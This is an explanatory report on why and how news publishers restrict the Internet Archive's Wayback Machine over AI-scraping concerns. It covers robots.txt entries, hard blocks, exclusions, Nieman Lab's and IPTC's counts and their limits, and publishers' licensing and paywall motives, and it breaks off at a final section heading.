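# News sites that restrict the Internet Archive over AI scraping

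## How does the Wayback Machine save a news story, and how can a site prevent it?

The Internet Archive is a US nonprofit digital library that Brewster Kahle founded in 1996. Its best-known service, the Wayback Machine, lets anyone look up saved copies of web pages. It has more than a trillion so far, and journalists, historians, lawyers and courts rely on it. Each copy is called a snapshot and is labeled with the date and time of its capture.

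Since 2025, a growing number of news publishers have tried to keep their stories out of the Wayback Machine. Deck and Tameez (2026) counted 382 such news sites by May 2026 in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, written for Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. The publishers worry that AI companies could take stories from the Archive's copies without asking or paying anyone.

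News archives are useful to AI developers because language models learn from text, and these archives contain a lot of professionally edited text, with a date on every piece that shows developers what was known when. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* argues that public archives grow more attractive as publishers block direct scraping (automated copying in bulk), sue over it or charge for it. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show what any company has done.

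### From publication to snapshot

Suppose a small daily paper publishes a story about a county board's vote to close a landfill. The story has its own web address and a headline on the paper's homepage.

Before the Archive can save the story, a crawler has to find it. A crawler, or bot, is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them. In the Internet Archive's podcast transcript *Wayback Machine Director* (2026), Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, says the Archive's crawlers save more than a billion addresses a day. They mostly follow links from one page to the next. The Archive also saves a page when an editor links to it in a Wikipedia article. Crawlers usually miss pages that nothing links to, according to the Internet Archive's help page, *Using the Wayback Machine*. A reader who doesn't want to wait can paste the address into a form called Save Page Now, which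 saves that one page once.

When the crawler reaches the landfill story, it requests the page from the newspaper's server and sends a name, called its user agent. The most important user agent in this dispute is archive.org_bot. The server returns the page with a three-digit status code, the Archive stores the result, and the snapshot becomes public three to ten hours later. Fourteen digits in the snapshot's address give the year, month, day, hour, minute and second of capture, so a copy captured at 9:15:30 on 4 March 2026 has the number 20260304091530.

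If the paper rewrites the story and the crawler later returns, the Archive has two snapshots, and its Changes feature shows the differences between them. The Intercept (2023), a US news site, described how a blogger used the Wayback Machine to show that The New York Times had heavily reworked a 2016 article about Bernie Sanders after publication.

To find a saved story months later, a person types its address into the Wayback Machine and picks a date from a calendar. A program can use an API, an interface through which programs request data in a structured form. In its guide for reporters, the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes APIs that check whether the Archive has saved a given address.

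A publisher can ask the Archive not to crawl its site, or block the crawler. It can also have the Archive hide the snapshots altogether or only filter them out of the APIs and listings.

### A request in robots.txt

The mildest measure is an entry in robots.txt, a public text file that a site's owner puts on the site for crawlers to read. Two lines are enough:

```
User-agent: archive.org_bot
Disallow: /
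```

A site can use its robots.txt file to ask the crawler named archive.org_bot not to fetch any page whose path begins with a slash. Every path on a site does, so the request covers the whole site. The convention dates from 1994 and has always depended on crawler operators choosing to cooperate. Deck (2026) points out in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that the file is voluntary guidance, not a technical barrier or a binding contract.

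A publisher can also forbid all crawlers except those it lists. Dow Jones did this in May 2026 for The Wall Street Journal and its other consumer news sites, and the Journal's list of permitted bots now has more than 60 names. Such a rule forbids any unlisted crawler, including an archive's, even if nobody at the company considered archives.

Crawler names matter, and publishers often get them wrong. In 2021 The New York Times disallowed a crawler called ia_archiver, which belonged to Alexa Internet, a web traffic company that Kahle had co-founded and that Amazon bought in 1999. According to The Intercept, Alexa supplied the Archive with enormous amounts of data until the end of 2020, so the Times's request came after the supply had stopped. At the end of 2025 the Times also disallowed archive.org_bot, according to a January 2026 Nieman Lab article that Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now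 Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes at length.

USA Today Co., the largest US newspaper chain and formerly called Gannett, added a similar mix of entries in 2025. Its sites in Nieman Lab's sample disallow both archive.org_bot and ia_archiver-web.archive.org. Graham told Deck and Tameez that the Wayback Machine does not use the second name, nor ia_archiver or ia_archiverbot. An entry for a crawler that nobody runs shows what the publisher wants but blocks nothing. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) also confuses the names, giving ia_archiverbot as the crawler that the Archive commonly uses.

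Even a robots.txt entry that names the right crawler may not keep the landfill story out, because the Archive has changed its policy. It used to check robots.txt twice, once when its crawler decided what to collect and again when a reader asked to see a snapshot. The second check used the site's current file, not the one in place on the day of capture. So if a newspaper folded and a speculator bought its lapsed domain and posted a robots.txt file that disallowed all crawlers, the Archive hid every snapshot of the paper.

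The Internet Archive said in *Robots.txt meant for search engines don't work well for web archives* (2017) that it received complaints about such cases almost daily. By then it had stopped consulting robots.txt when crawling or displaying US government and military sites, and was "looking to do this more broadly". Site owners who objected could email the Archive.

Ed Summers, a web archivist, objected on his blog inkdroid (2017) that dropping robots.txt would be a step backwards because the file, though flawed, was part of a needed conversation between publishers and archives. Several readers who commented on the Archive's announcement suggested the narrower fix of following the file as it stood on the day each page was captured. That would have solved the problem of lapsed domains and still given publishers a say over new copies.

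It is unclear whether the Archive still follows robots.txt. The Intercept read the 2017 announcement as a plan to ignore the file for all sites. In 2021, Luu added a note to *The googlebot monopoly*, an essay on how sites treat crawlers, reporting that the Archive was saving pages despite robots.txt blocks. But the Archive's help page still lists robots.txt as one reason a site may be missing. At least some of that page is out of date, since it recommends installing a toolbar from Alexa, which closed in 2022. Archive-It, the Archive's subscription service for libraries and other institutions, follows robots.txt by default and lets subscribers override it.

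Robots.txt doesn't delete the Archive's existing copies, and a publisher that relies on it alone should expect those copies to stay visible and the Archive to make at least some new ones.

A robots.txt file also covers only the domain on which it sits, a limit that no archive policy could remove. A snapshot of the landfill story sits on the Archive's domain, under the Archive's own robots.txt. Heer, in *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, notes that neither the Archive nor AI scrapers apply the original site's rules to the archived copy. An AI company's crawler could therefore follow the newspaper's robots.txt and still collect the story from the Archive.

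### A hard block

In a hard block, the publisher's own servers refuse to send pages to a crawler. The server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles the publisher's traffic, checks the name the crawler gives and its network address against a block list, and returns an error instead of the story if it finds a match. Archive-It suggests that subscribers who have trouble with a site send its owner the crawler's name and range of network addresses so that the owner can let it in, and a publisher needs the same information to block it.

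The New York Times confirmed to Nieman Lab that it hard-blocks the Archive's crawlers, in addition to its request in robots.txt. The Financial Times blocks any bot that tries to copy subscriber-only stories, including the Archive's. Most of its stories are for subscribers, so usually only the free ones reach the Wayback Machine. People Inc. hard-blocks bots by default. When it adopted that default at the beginning of 2026, the number of bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000, Deck reports.

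A hard block prevents new snapshots of the landfill story. Save Page Now should fail as well, because it also sends the Archive's machines to fetch the page. A failed attempt may still appear on the Wayback Machine's calendar, which colours each capture by status code. A good copy gets a blue dot, and an error in the 400s, such as the standard "forbidden" reply, gets an orange one.

Snapshots from before the block stay visible, because a block on the publisher's servers does not affect files already stored on the Archive's. A few new pages may still be saved after the block, because the Archive also takes in material from other organisations' crawls, and a block aimed at archive.org_bot does not stop a crawler that uses a different name.

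### Exclusion from public view

A publisher needs the Archive's cooperation to hide old snapshots. The Archive can exclude a site, or some of its pages, by removing them from public view in the Wayback Machine. When Nieman Lab looked up the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. paper in Iowa, for its January 2026 report, it got only this message: "Sorry. This URL has been excluded from the Wayback Machine."

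According to the Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*, a site owner can request exclusion by sending an email with the web addresses, the period to exclude and the period during which they controlled the site. Staff review the request but do not guarantee the outcome. The owner can also file the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* form, which requires them to show that they controlled the site for the relevant period, such as by having registered its domain name. Each form covers one domain, so a chain with two hundred papers would have to file two hundred forms unless it made a separate arrangement.

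The question about dates solves the lapsed-domain problem, because a speculator who bought the newspaper's old address last year has grounds to hide last year's pages but not the decades of journalism before them.

An exclusion can cover only some of a site's stories. In 2023, The Intercept noticed that certain Times stories were unavailable in the Wayback Machine and inferred that the paper had asked the Archive to exclude them. Whether the Archive keeps copying an excluded site seems to depend on the request. In replies to readers under the 2017 announcement, Graham wrote that owners could ask the Archive to remove existing content, stop crawling, or do both.

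Old copies of an excluded site disappear from view but probably survive in storage. Archive Team's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine/Former exclusions*, which volunteers maintain, records exclusions that the Archive later lifted. Tom's Hardware, a computer review site, was on the excluded list in August 2022 but not a year later.

An older lawsuit also suggests that the Archive keeps at least some of the pages it hides. In 2009 the software company Chordiant asked a US court to make its opponent, Netbula, disable a robots.txt file. Under the Archive's policy at the time, the file was hiding old snapshots that Chordiant wanted as evidence. The request made sense only if the Archive still had the pages, and an Archive employee gave a sworn statement supporting it. This evidence doesn't prove that the Archive keeps everything it hides, and the Archive's help pages don't distinguish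 between excluding pages and removing them.

### Filtering articles out of the API and the listings

The Guardian took a milder approach, limiting what the Archive makes available without blocking its crawler. Robert Hahn, the paper's head of business affairs and licensing, told Nieman Lab in a report quoted by Techdirt that access logs had shown frequent visits from the Archive. The paper worked with the Archive to remove Guardian content from the Archive's APIs and filter article pages out of the Wayback Machine's URLs interface. Readers can still open saved copies of the paper's landing pages, such as regional homepages and topic pages.

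Hahn was more worried about the API than about the Wayback Machine. In remarks that Heer quotes, he said that AI businesses want "readily available, structured databases of content" and that the API would have been an obvious place to get them. He considered the Wayback Machine "less risky" because its data are less well organised.

*Internet Archive API*, a tutorial for social scientists, demonstrates a software package called archiveRetriever on a New York Times article. The user specifies where the headline, author's name, date and body text appear on the page, and the program extracts them from the archived copy. Given a long list of addresses, the same few lines of code would produce a table of articles. The package is meant for research, and the Archive limits how fast anyone can make requests, but a company assembling training data would want much the same table.

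Such a company would also need a long list of addresses. The Wayback Machine has a feature that lists the addresses it holds for a given site. Graham said in the Internet Archive's podcast that the Archive has switched this feature off for some publishers at their request, including the Times. This removes the easiest way for a program to find the addresses of thousands of old stories, though it does not by itself stop a person who already knows a story's address from opening it.

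The Guardian's arrangement lets the Archive keep its existing copies and make new ones, but it restricts access to the articles in both. WIRED describes the articles as harder for regular people to reach, though a reader with the exact address may still get through. If the landfill story had appeared in a paper with these terms, someone in 2040 could open that morning's homepage and read the headline, but quite possibly couldn't open the article.

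## How many news sites restrict the Archive, and how were they counted?

Most published figures come from two counts by Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab, one from January 2026 and one from May. Both rely on sites' robots.txt files, which anyone can read. This makes restrictions in those files much easier to count than the blocks a publisher runs on its own servers or its private arrangements with the Archive.

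### The January count

Deck and Tameez used a database built by the journalist Ben Welsh for their first count. Welsh's open-source project, homepages.news, has saved screenshots, robots.txt files and lists of links from news homepages since March 2022. According to beSpacific's *News homepages, archived*, the project covers more than 1,100 sites in 32 countries and 17 languages and keeps its screenshots on the Internet Archive. Welsh and a volunteer, Alex Garcia, were already using the robots.txt files to track which sites disallowed crawlers from OpenAI, Google's AI products and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes bulk copies of web pages. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reported that Welsh's system checked 1,156 publishers' files every day.

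By January 2026 the database held 1,167 sites. Deck and Tameez searched the sites' robots.txt files for four user agents: archive.org_bot, Archive-It, ia_archiver-web.archive.org and Special_archiver. They took these names from Dark Visitors, a service that tracks crawlers, because the Archive had not answered their requests to confirm which crawlers it ran. They found that 241 sites in nine countries, about 21% of the database, disallowed at least one of the four.

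The one-fifth share in Welsh's list can't be generalized to all news sites, because the list is not a random sample and a single US company, USA Today Co., owns 18% of the sites on it.

USA Today Co. owns most of the 241 sites. The January article, in a passage that Techdirt quotes, put its share at 87%, or about 210 sites, while the May article put it at about 80%, or about 193. The higher figure fits better with the company's 18% share of the database, which also comes to about 210 sites. If that figure is right, practically every USA Today Co. site in the database disallowed the Archive. The entries were also identical across the chain. Techdirt took this for a company-wide decision, and no other explanation seems likely.

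In the January count, one very large chain, USA Today Co., disallowed the Archive. About 31 of the 957 sites outside the chain also did, or 3%. Using the May article's figure of 80% instead gives 48 sites, or 5%.

### The May count

In May, Deck and Tameez reported 382 sites restricting the Archive in ten countries. About 355 (93%) were in the US, and 342 (about 90%) were local. That leaves roughly 27 sites abroad and about a dozen US sites that aren't local. heise online's *Fighting AI training* lists El País and Le Monde among the European sites and reports none from Germany.

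By May several more chains had begun restricting the Archive. Many of the 382 sites belong to five of the seven largest local news publishers in the US: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. The hedge fund Alden Global Capital owns the last two. If USA Today Co. kept the entries it had in January, its sites still made up at least half of the 382.

With owners this large, the number of sites is a poor measure of the number of decisions. In July 2025 Alden ran the same editorial in more than 60 of its daily papers. It could presumably also change the robots.txt files of 60 papers at once, and that single decision would raise the count by 60.

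Later reports often lose these distinctions. Techdirt's headline, *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), uses "blocking" where Nieman Lab's used "limiting", although an entry in robots.txt is only a request. All 342 local sites in the count are separate from the other 40, which would include The New York Times, but *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) describes more than 340 US news sites that are mostly local but include national titles such as the Times.

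### Why 141 more sites is not a growth rate

Deck and Tameez counted 241 sites in January and 382 in May, but between the counts they changed both the sites they looked at and the names they looked for. The 59% difference therefore doesn't show how much the number of sites grew in those four months or so, though heise online reported it as growth of more than 50%.

Some of the 141 additional sites were in Welsh's database, and the reporters found others by checking robots.txt files themselves. The January figure could not include sites outside the database, even if they had disallowed the Archive for years. The hand search may also have favoured the big chains. After finding a few papers from one chain, the reporters would naturally check the rest, and they would often find the same restriction because chains tend to use the same file on all their sites.

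Between the January and May counts, Deck and Tameez expanded their list of crawler names from four to seven. After confirming that Heritrix belonged to the Archive, they added it and two variants, My-heritrix-crawler and heritrix/3.3.0. Heritrix does much of the Archive's crawling. According to Fines Schlumberger, the Archive designed it in 2003 with the national libraries of Norway and Iceland, and it is free software, so other institutions can run it too. If a newspaper disallowed Heritrix in 2020, named none of the original four crawlers, and hasn't changed its robots.txt file since, it would be missing from the January count but included in the May one.

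Some sites surely added entries between January and May, but nobody can tell how many from the two totals. Measuring growth would require checking the same sites for the same names on both dates. Welsh's project could make this possible because it has been saving robots.txt files since 2022.

The change in method also means that the May count can't be turned into a percentage. Some of the 382 sites were never among the 1,167, so dividing one number by the other to get 33% would be wrong. The May count is best read as a minimum because, as Deck and Tameez point out, they did not check every local news site in the US.

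### The trouble with names

Counting robots.txt entries accurately requires a reliable list of the Archive's crawler names, which nobody outside the Archive has. Dark Visitors' *Internet Archive* confidently identifies archive.org_bot as the Wayback Machine's crawler. It also lists heritrix and ia_archiver as the Archive's, but asks readers to get in touch if they think this is wrong. For ia_archiver-web.archive.org, Dark Visitors lists the Archive as the operator and the country of origin as "unknown". Graham disputes that the Archive operates ia_archiver-web.archive.org, ia_archiver or ia_archiverbot.

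The counts do not all include the same names:

| User agent | January count | May count | Originality AI's count | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| archive.org_bot | yes | yes | no | The Wayback Machine |
| Archive-It | yes | yes | no | The Archive's subscription service |
| Special_archiver | yes | yes | no | Probably the Archive |
| Heritrix and two variants | no | yes | no | The Archive, and possibly other institutions |
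| ia_archiver-web.archive.org | yes | yes | no | Not the Wayback Machine, says Graham |
| ia_archiver | no | no | no | Formerly Alexa Internet; not the Wayback Machine, says Graham |
| ia_archiverbot | no | no | yes | Not the Wayback Machine, says Graham |

Deck and Tameez knew about Graham's objection but kept ia_archiver-web.archive.org, reasoning that publishers disallow it because they believe it is the Archive's. That choice is reasonable for counting publishers who want to keep the Archive out, but less suitable for counting sites that the Archive can no longer copy.

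The choice makes little difference to the January figure, because the USA Today Co. sites also disallow archive.org_bot, which is a real crawler name. At most 31 of the 241 sites, or 48 if the company's share is at the lower estimate, could have been relying on a name that the Wayback Machine doesn't use. The 141 sites added in May can't be checked this way, because the totals don't show which names each site disallowed.

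The list also omits ia_archiver, so neither Nieman Lab figure includes sites that disallow only that name. Disallowing it made sense while Alexa's crawler was still supplying the Archive. The Intercept found that as late as 2015 the Wayback Machine still gave site owners instructions for excluding their sites through robots.txt, and that news sites including The Washington Post disallowed ia_archiver. The New York Times also started with ia_archiver, and would have met the January criteria only because it later added archive.org_bot.

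The problem is worst for the count by Originality AI, a company that makes tools for detecting AI-written text and plagiarism. WIRED reported in April that the company's analysis had found 23 major news sites blocking ia_archiverbot. If Graham is right, the Wayback Machine doesn't use that crawler, so none of the requests to it are evidence that a site keeps the Archive out. Some of the 23 sites may well do so by other means.

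Fortune (2026) then combined the two figures, reporting that the 23 organisations were "among the 241 sites" that denied the Archive's crawler access, but no one had shown this. Nieman Lab hadn't looked for ia_archiverbot, so a site that disallowed only that name would be among the 23 but not the 241. The lists probably overlap, since Fortune names USA Today and The New York Times among the 23, but measuring the overlap would require comparing the two lists.

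### A later count

Fines Schlumberger still cited Nieman Lab's May figure in late November 2026. A more recent survey has a different purpose. Every month IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, crawls a list of major news publishers to check whether they keep the embedded information that identifies a photograph and its owner. According to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), the latest run was on 1 November and covered 477 sites in 122 countries.

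The crawler also reads each site's robots.txt file. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports these results for just over 500 publishers, a larger group because it includes those that blocked IPTC's own crawler. In this larger group, 10.6% disallow archive.org_bot and 11.4% disallow ia_archiver. Some sites disallow both, so adding the percentages would count them twice.

The November run scored only 21 US sites, so no single chain can dominate this survey as USA Today Co. dominated Nieman Lab's. That makes it a better guide to how common these entries are among large publishers worldwide. In the survey, 41.3% of publishers disallow Common Crawl's crawler, more than any other crawler, and 38.1% disallow OpenAI's GPTBot. Publishers are about four times as likely to disallow Common Crawl's crawler as archive.org_bot.

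Still, 10.6% is well above the 3% to 5% in Welsh's database excluding USA Today Co. Some of the difference may be real growth between January and November, and some must come from the lists including different publishers. Different counting rules probably also contribute. In January, Nieman Lab counted sites that "explicitly disallow" a named Archive crawler, while IPTC records whether each crawler may fetch the site's root. By IPTC's rule, a site that forbids every crawler except those it lists, as The Wall Street Journal now does, would count as disallowing archive.org_bot without naming it.

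IPTC's figures suggest that such rules are fairly common. Around 5% of the publishers disallow obscure crawlers such as Jetslide and ViennaTinyBot, but only 1.2% disallow Microsoft's search crawler. One would expect this pattern if some sites forbid everything and then make exceptions for search engines. It could also come from publishers copying long ready-made lists of crawlers, since almost a quarter of the sites disallow 21 or more of the 63 that IPTC tracks. In either case, some publishers may have disallowed the Archive's crawlers without thinking about it.

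### What robots.txt leaves out

Some restrictions would not appear in any of these counts. The Guardian's filtering arrangement with the Archive needs no robots.txt entry, and a site that used only a hard block would also be missing from the 382.

Researchers can test for hard blocks, but this takes more work than reading robots.txt. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in robots.txt. They separately measured whether sites refused requests sent under an AI crawler's name. The same test would partly work for archive.org_bot, but a server that also checks network addresses might refuse a researcher using that name and still admit the Archive.

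Exclusions don't show up in robots.txt either. Deck and Tameez's count treats the Des Moines Register, which is excluded, the same as a USA Today Co. paper that has only added two entries to its robots.txt file. The closest thing to a public register of exclusions is Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*, last revised in August 2026. It covers websites of all kinds and can include only the exclusions that someone has noticed.

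The count could also err in the opposite direction, because the Archive may still be taking new snapshots of some of the 382 sites if it no longer follows robots.txt. heise online wrote that the Archive seemed to be complying with the recent requests, and gave El País and Le Monde as examples. This is some evidence that the requests work, but the same gap in the record would appear if the newspapers' servers were refusing the crawler.

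For the same reason, nobody can work out from these counts how many snapshots the Archive has lost. The number of snapshots can fall steeply for reasons unrelated to publishers. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet*, reported an 87% drop across 100 news publications and traced it to a "breakdown" in archiving projects. Nieman Lab counted 1.2 million homepage snapshots of these sites between 1 January and 15 May 2025, but only 148,628 in the almost equally long period between 17 May and 1 October. USA Today Co. added its robots.txt entries in the same year, so anyone who knew about those entries and the drop, but not the breakdown, could easily have blamed publishers for the whole loss.

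Entries in robots.txt also don't include a reason. Publishers' statements connect the recent ones to AI, but Fines Schlumberger points out that the Times disallowed one of the crawlers associated with the Archive in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Washington Post's entry for ia_archiver is even older. A count of robots.txt files doesn't distinguish these older entries from those added because of AI.

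## What do publishers say they are protecting?

Several publishers have explained publicly why they restrict the Archive, and their statements mix three aims: getting paid when AI companies train on their stories, stopping readers from getting around paywalls, and deciding which automated programs may use their sites at all. One publisher can have all three aims, but each calls for a different kind of restriction.

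### Payment for AI training

The Guardian's reason is the narrowest. Robert Hahn worried mainly about AI companies using the Archive's API, and the paper's restrictions fit that worry. He didn't blame the Archive, which he said "tends to be good citizens" (quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap*, 2026). He attributed the problem to unintended consequences, where others abuse something built for good purposes. The Guardian's website has no paywall, so a loss of subscribers can't be the motive.

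Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, called the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource" in an April 2026 video about why his magazine blocks it. He worried that anything saved there would go to the big AI companies and also to "everybody who's building some kind of subsidiary AI," as quoted on an Internet Archive help page about the dispute. This argument is broader than Hahn's. A publisher can negotiate with or sue a handful of large companies, but not hundreds of small developers it has never heard of, so Thompson's worry would remain even if every large AI company bought a licence.

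The New York Times has given two different reasons. In January 2026 a spokesperson objected that the Wayback Machine "provides unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies, without authorization, according to a Nieman Lab report quoted by Techdirt. This objection applies even if no AI company has ever copied a Times story from the Archive. Another spokesperson, Graham James, later made an objection that depends on such copying. He told reporters that AI companies were using Times content on the Archive illegally and "to directly compete with us", according to The Next Web. He presumably meant that people who get their news from a chatbot don't visit the Times.

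The hedge fund Alden's daily papers ran a shared editorial in July 2025 criticising OpenAI and other AI companies for training on news without paying for it. They wrote that getting publishers' permission and compensating them fairly was "the right, just and American thing to do". Deck and Tameez note that both Alden chains are also suing OpenAI and Microsoft, in the same litigation as the Times. The editorial is only indirect evidence of why these papers restrict the Archive, but it shows that Alden wants AI companies to get permission as well as pay. A free copy on someone else's site makes it harder for Alden to secure either.

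### How a free copy affects the price of a licence

Some news companies already earn large sums from AI licences. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and The Times of London, agreed to give OpenAI current and archived stories, as OpenAI announced in *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). The deal runs for five years and is reportedly worth more than $250 million, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*.

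In March 2026 News Corp signed a second big deal, with Meta. Roush (2026), in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*, quotes The Wall Street Journal's own report that Meta will pay up to $50 million a year for at least three years. The deal lets Meta look up new stories to answer users' questions and train on other material "such as story archives". If both figures are right, the two deals together bring News Corp about $100 million a year.

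Other publishers have since signed deals with AI companies. CNN agreed a multiyear deal with Google in October 2026 (Sicurella, 2026, *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content*). CNN said the deal fitted an AI strategy that safeguards its intellectual property. USA Today Co. used almost the same phrase to explain its restrictions on the Archive. In November, the Associated Press became the first news publisher that Anthropic has paid (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). Until then, Anthropic had relied on fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

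A publisher can charge less for such a licence if the buyer can get the same text for free. Suppose the owner of the small daily paper that covered the landfill vote offers its archive to an AI company, which thinks the text is worth $5 million to it. (All figures here are invented.) The company could instead collect most of the stories from the Wayback Machine, which would cost $500,000 in engineers' time plus a lawsuit risk that the company values at $1 million. It therefore has little reason to pay the newspaper much more than $1.5 million. If the Archive's copies disappear and no other free source exists, the most it would pay rises towards $5 million.

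By this reasoning, restricting the Archive helps a publisher even if no AI company has used it yet, because the possibility that one could weakens the publisher's bargaining position. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt and opposes the restrictions, describes much the same motive. In *Preserving the Web in the Age of AI*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast Future Knowledge, he said publishers fear that a backdoor to their content makes the negotiation "a different proposition". He thinks the fear is misplaced and that publishers will come to see their response as a huge mistake.

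The example makes the Archive look like a better substitute than it is. Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer on the same podcast, said that a customer who pays for a Reddit licence also gets metadata, technical infrastructure and someone to ask about how the data works. The same point applies to newspapers. Mark Graham says the Archive generally doesn't offer its holdings in bulk and that people see them one page at a time through a "thin straw". The condition that no other free source exists is also hard to meet, since other organisations copy news sites too.

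AI companies are also changing what they want to buy. Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing deals, had logged 99 by September 2026 and sees training becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Mike Reed, who runs USA Today Co., told investors in 2025 that AI companies had become more open to fair deals. Poynter reports that he attributed this partly to their move into search, where they need up-to-date information. A snapshot that becomes public hours after capture is a poor substitute for a live news feed, so the Archive competes mainly with the sale of old stories. The Meta deal suggests that old stories can still be sold, though the reported figure doesn't separate them from new ones.

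USA Today Co. has been the most open about the link between blocking and selling. In 2025 it licensed its content to the AI search engine Perplexity, began taking measures against unauthorized scraping, and added the Archive's crawlers to its sites' robots.txt files. In a 2026 statement quoted in MediaPost's *Driving Digital*, Reed said the company was preparing for growth in AI licensing, partly by digitizing more of its "very large, archived content base" and "deploying blocking technology". Some of what it is digitizing presumably appeared only in print. The Wayback Machine can't have copied those stories from the company's websites, so blocking its crawler doesn't protect their value.

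USA Today Co. needs the money from AI licensing. Its revenue fell 7.4% to $519.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, and it announced a programme to cut annual costs by $100 million, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*. AI licensing seems to be one of its few growing sources of revenue. Digiday's *USA Today Co.'s AI licensing deals drive 'notable' revenue in Q1* reports that the company's "other" digital revenue more than doubled to $33.75 million in the first quarter. That category also includes syndication and affiliate income, and the company didn't say how much of it came from AI. Even if all of it did, it would equal only about 6.5% of the company's third-quarter revenue.

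Most publishers would probably get far less, if they can get a deal at all. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, calls News Corp's agreement with OpenAI an exception that the rest of the industry misreads. He said in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves". If he is right, many of the local papers that restrict the Archive are protecting licensing income they will never receive.

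They might still do better as part of a group. In October 2026 the Times joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for AI licensing (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Publishers that are suing also have a reason to protect the value of their archives, because a lawsuit can end in a commercial deal, as the Brazilian newspaper Folha's case against OpenAI did (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*).

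### Keeping readers behind the paywall

The Financial Times bars bots, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and the Internet Archive, from copying its subscriber-only stories, according to *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. The case for the rule is that a newspaper that depends on subscriptions sells access to its stories, and a public copy gives that access away, whatever the copier's purpose. The rule also matches the division between free and paid stories that the site's readers already know.

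Besides AI scraping, publishers worry about members of the public who use the Archive to get around paywalls, according to *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive* (2026), an article in The Conversation. In its January statement, the Times objected to unfettered access "including by AI companies", which implies that it also objects to such access by others, and that could include these readers.

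Whether a snapshot exposes a paid story depends on how the paywall works. Some sites send the whole story to the reader's browser and then cover it with a request to subscribe. Others allow each new visitor a few free stories. A crawler can save the full text if it ignores the request or looks like a new visitor every time, and the Wayback Machine will then show that text to anyone who has the address. If the publisher's server withholds the text until a subscriber logs in, the crawler gets only the opening lines. A publisher concerned only about readers getting around its paywall could therefore withhold the text this way without restricting the Archive.

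AI developers can also get paywalled articles through web archives. *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (Reisner, 2025), an investigation published in The Atlantic in November 2025, reported that the nonprofit web archive Common Crawl had passed paywalled journalism to AI companies. Common Crawl's executive director told the magazine that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. Five months after the investigation, Thompson explained why The Atlantic blocks the Wayback Machine. Common Crawl publishes its copies in bulk and the Wayback Machine doesn't, so the Common Crawl case is weak evidence about the Wayback Machine, but a publisher could understandably treat them alike.

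Paywalls and archive licences also tend to protect stories of different ages. People who try to get around a paywall usually want a recent story, while an archive licence covers mostly old ones. A publisher concerned only about its paywall would therefore have little reason to hide a county board story from 2009, but a publisher hoping to sell its back catalogue would have one.

Karl Bode, a critic of the chains who writes for Techdirt, objects that they put what remains of local news behind a paywall and then keep it out of the Archive, which he says makes work harder for every journalist who needs the historical record. He adds that many of the complaining owners never went into journalism to serve the public. That may be a fair criticism of a hedge fund, but it doesn't show that the owners are wrong about what a free copy costs them.

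### Control of all automated access

USA Today Co. told Nieman Lab that its restrictions were about "safeguarding our intellectual property". It also says the policy covers all scraping bots and doesn't single out the Archive. The strongest argument for such a policy is that a publisher can't know what each of thousands of bots will do with a story, or who will end up with the copy, so it should refuse any bot whose operator hasn't agreed terms with it.

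The company's robots.txt files are consistent with this. They name crawlers associated with the Archive, but a site has to name any particular bot it wants to refuse. The Des Moines Register's exclusion is harder to explain. Exclusions normally begin with a request from the owner, so somebody at the company probably made a decision about the Archive specifically, at least for that paper.

Albert suggested a legal reason for having one rule for all bots, but stressed that it was a guess. A publisher fighting AI companies over scraping can make a simpler argument if it refuses every bot than if it has to explain why it allows some. Publishers also have a financial reason, because they pay for the traffic that bots generate, and Albert said some companies request pages on a scale that sites can't afford. A small site may know only that its bills have jumped, and may lack the expertise to tell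 an archive's crawler from an AI company's.

Masnick added that some small sites dislike AI and use whatever setting they find to opt out of it, without thinking about archives. None of this excuses a company as large as USA Today Co. from telling bots apart. The Wall Street Journal does this with a list of permitted bots, and a publisher with such a list can add an archive to it.

Albert considered another possible motive, hiding changes to stories, and didn't believe it was why the Times blocks the Archive. Albert follows an automated account that posts the paper's headline changes, and thinks the Times does correct stories without announcing it. Readers who have used the Wayback Machine to see how newspapers rewrote stories may suspect this motive.

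### An older argument about libraries

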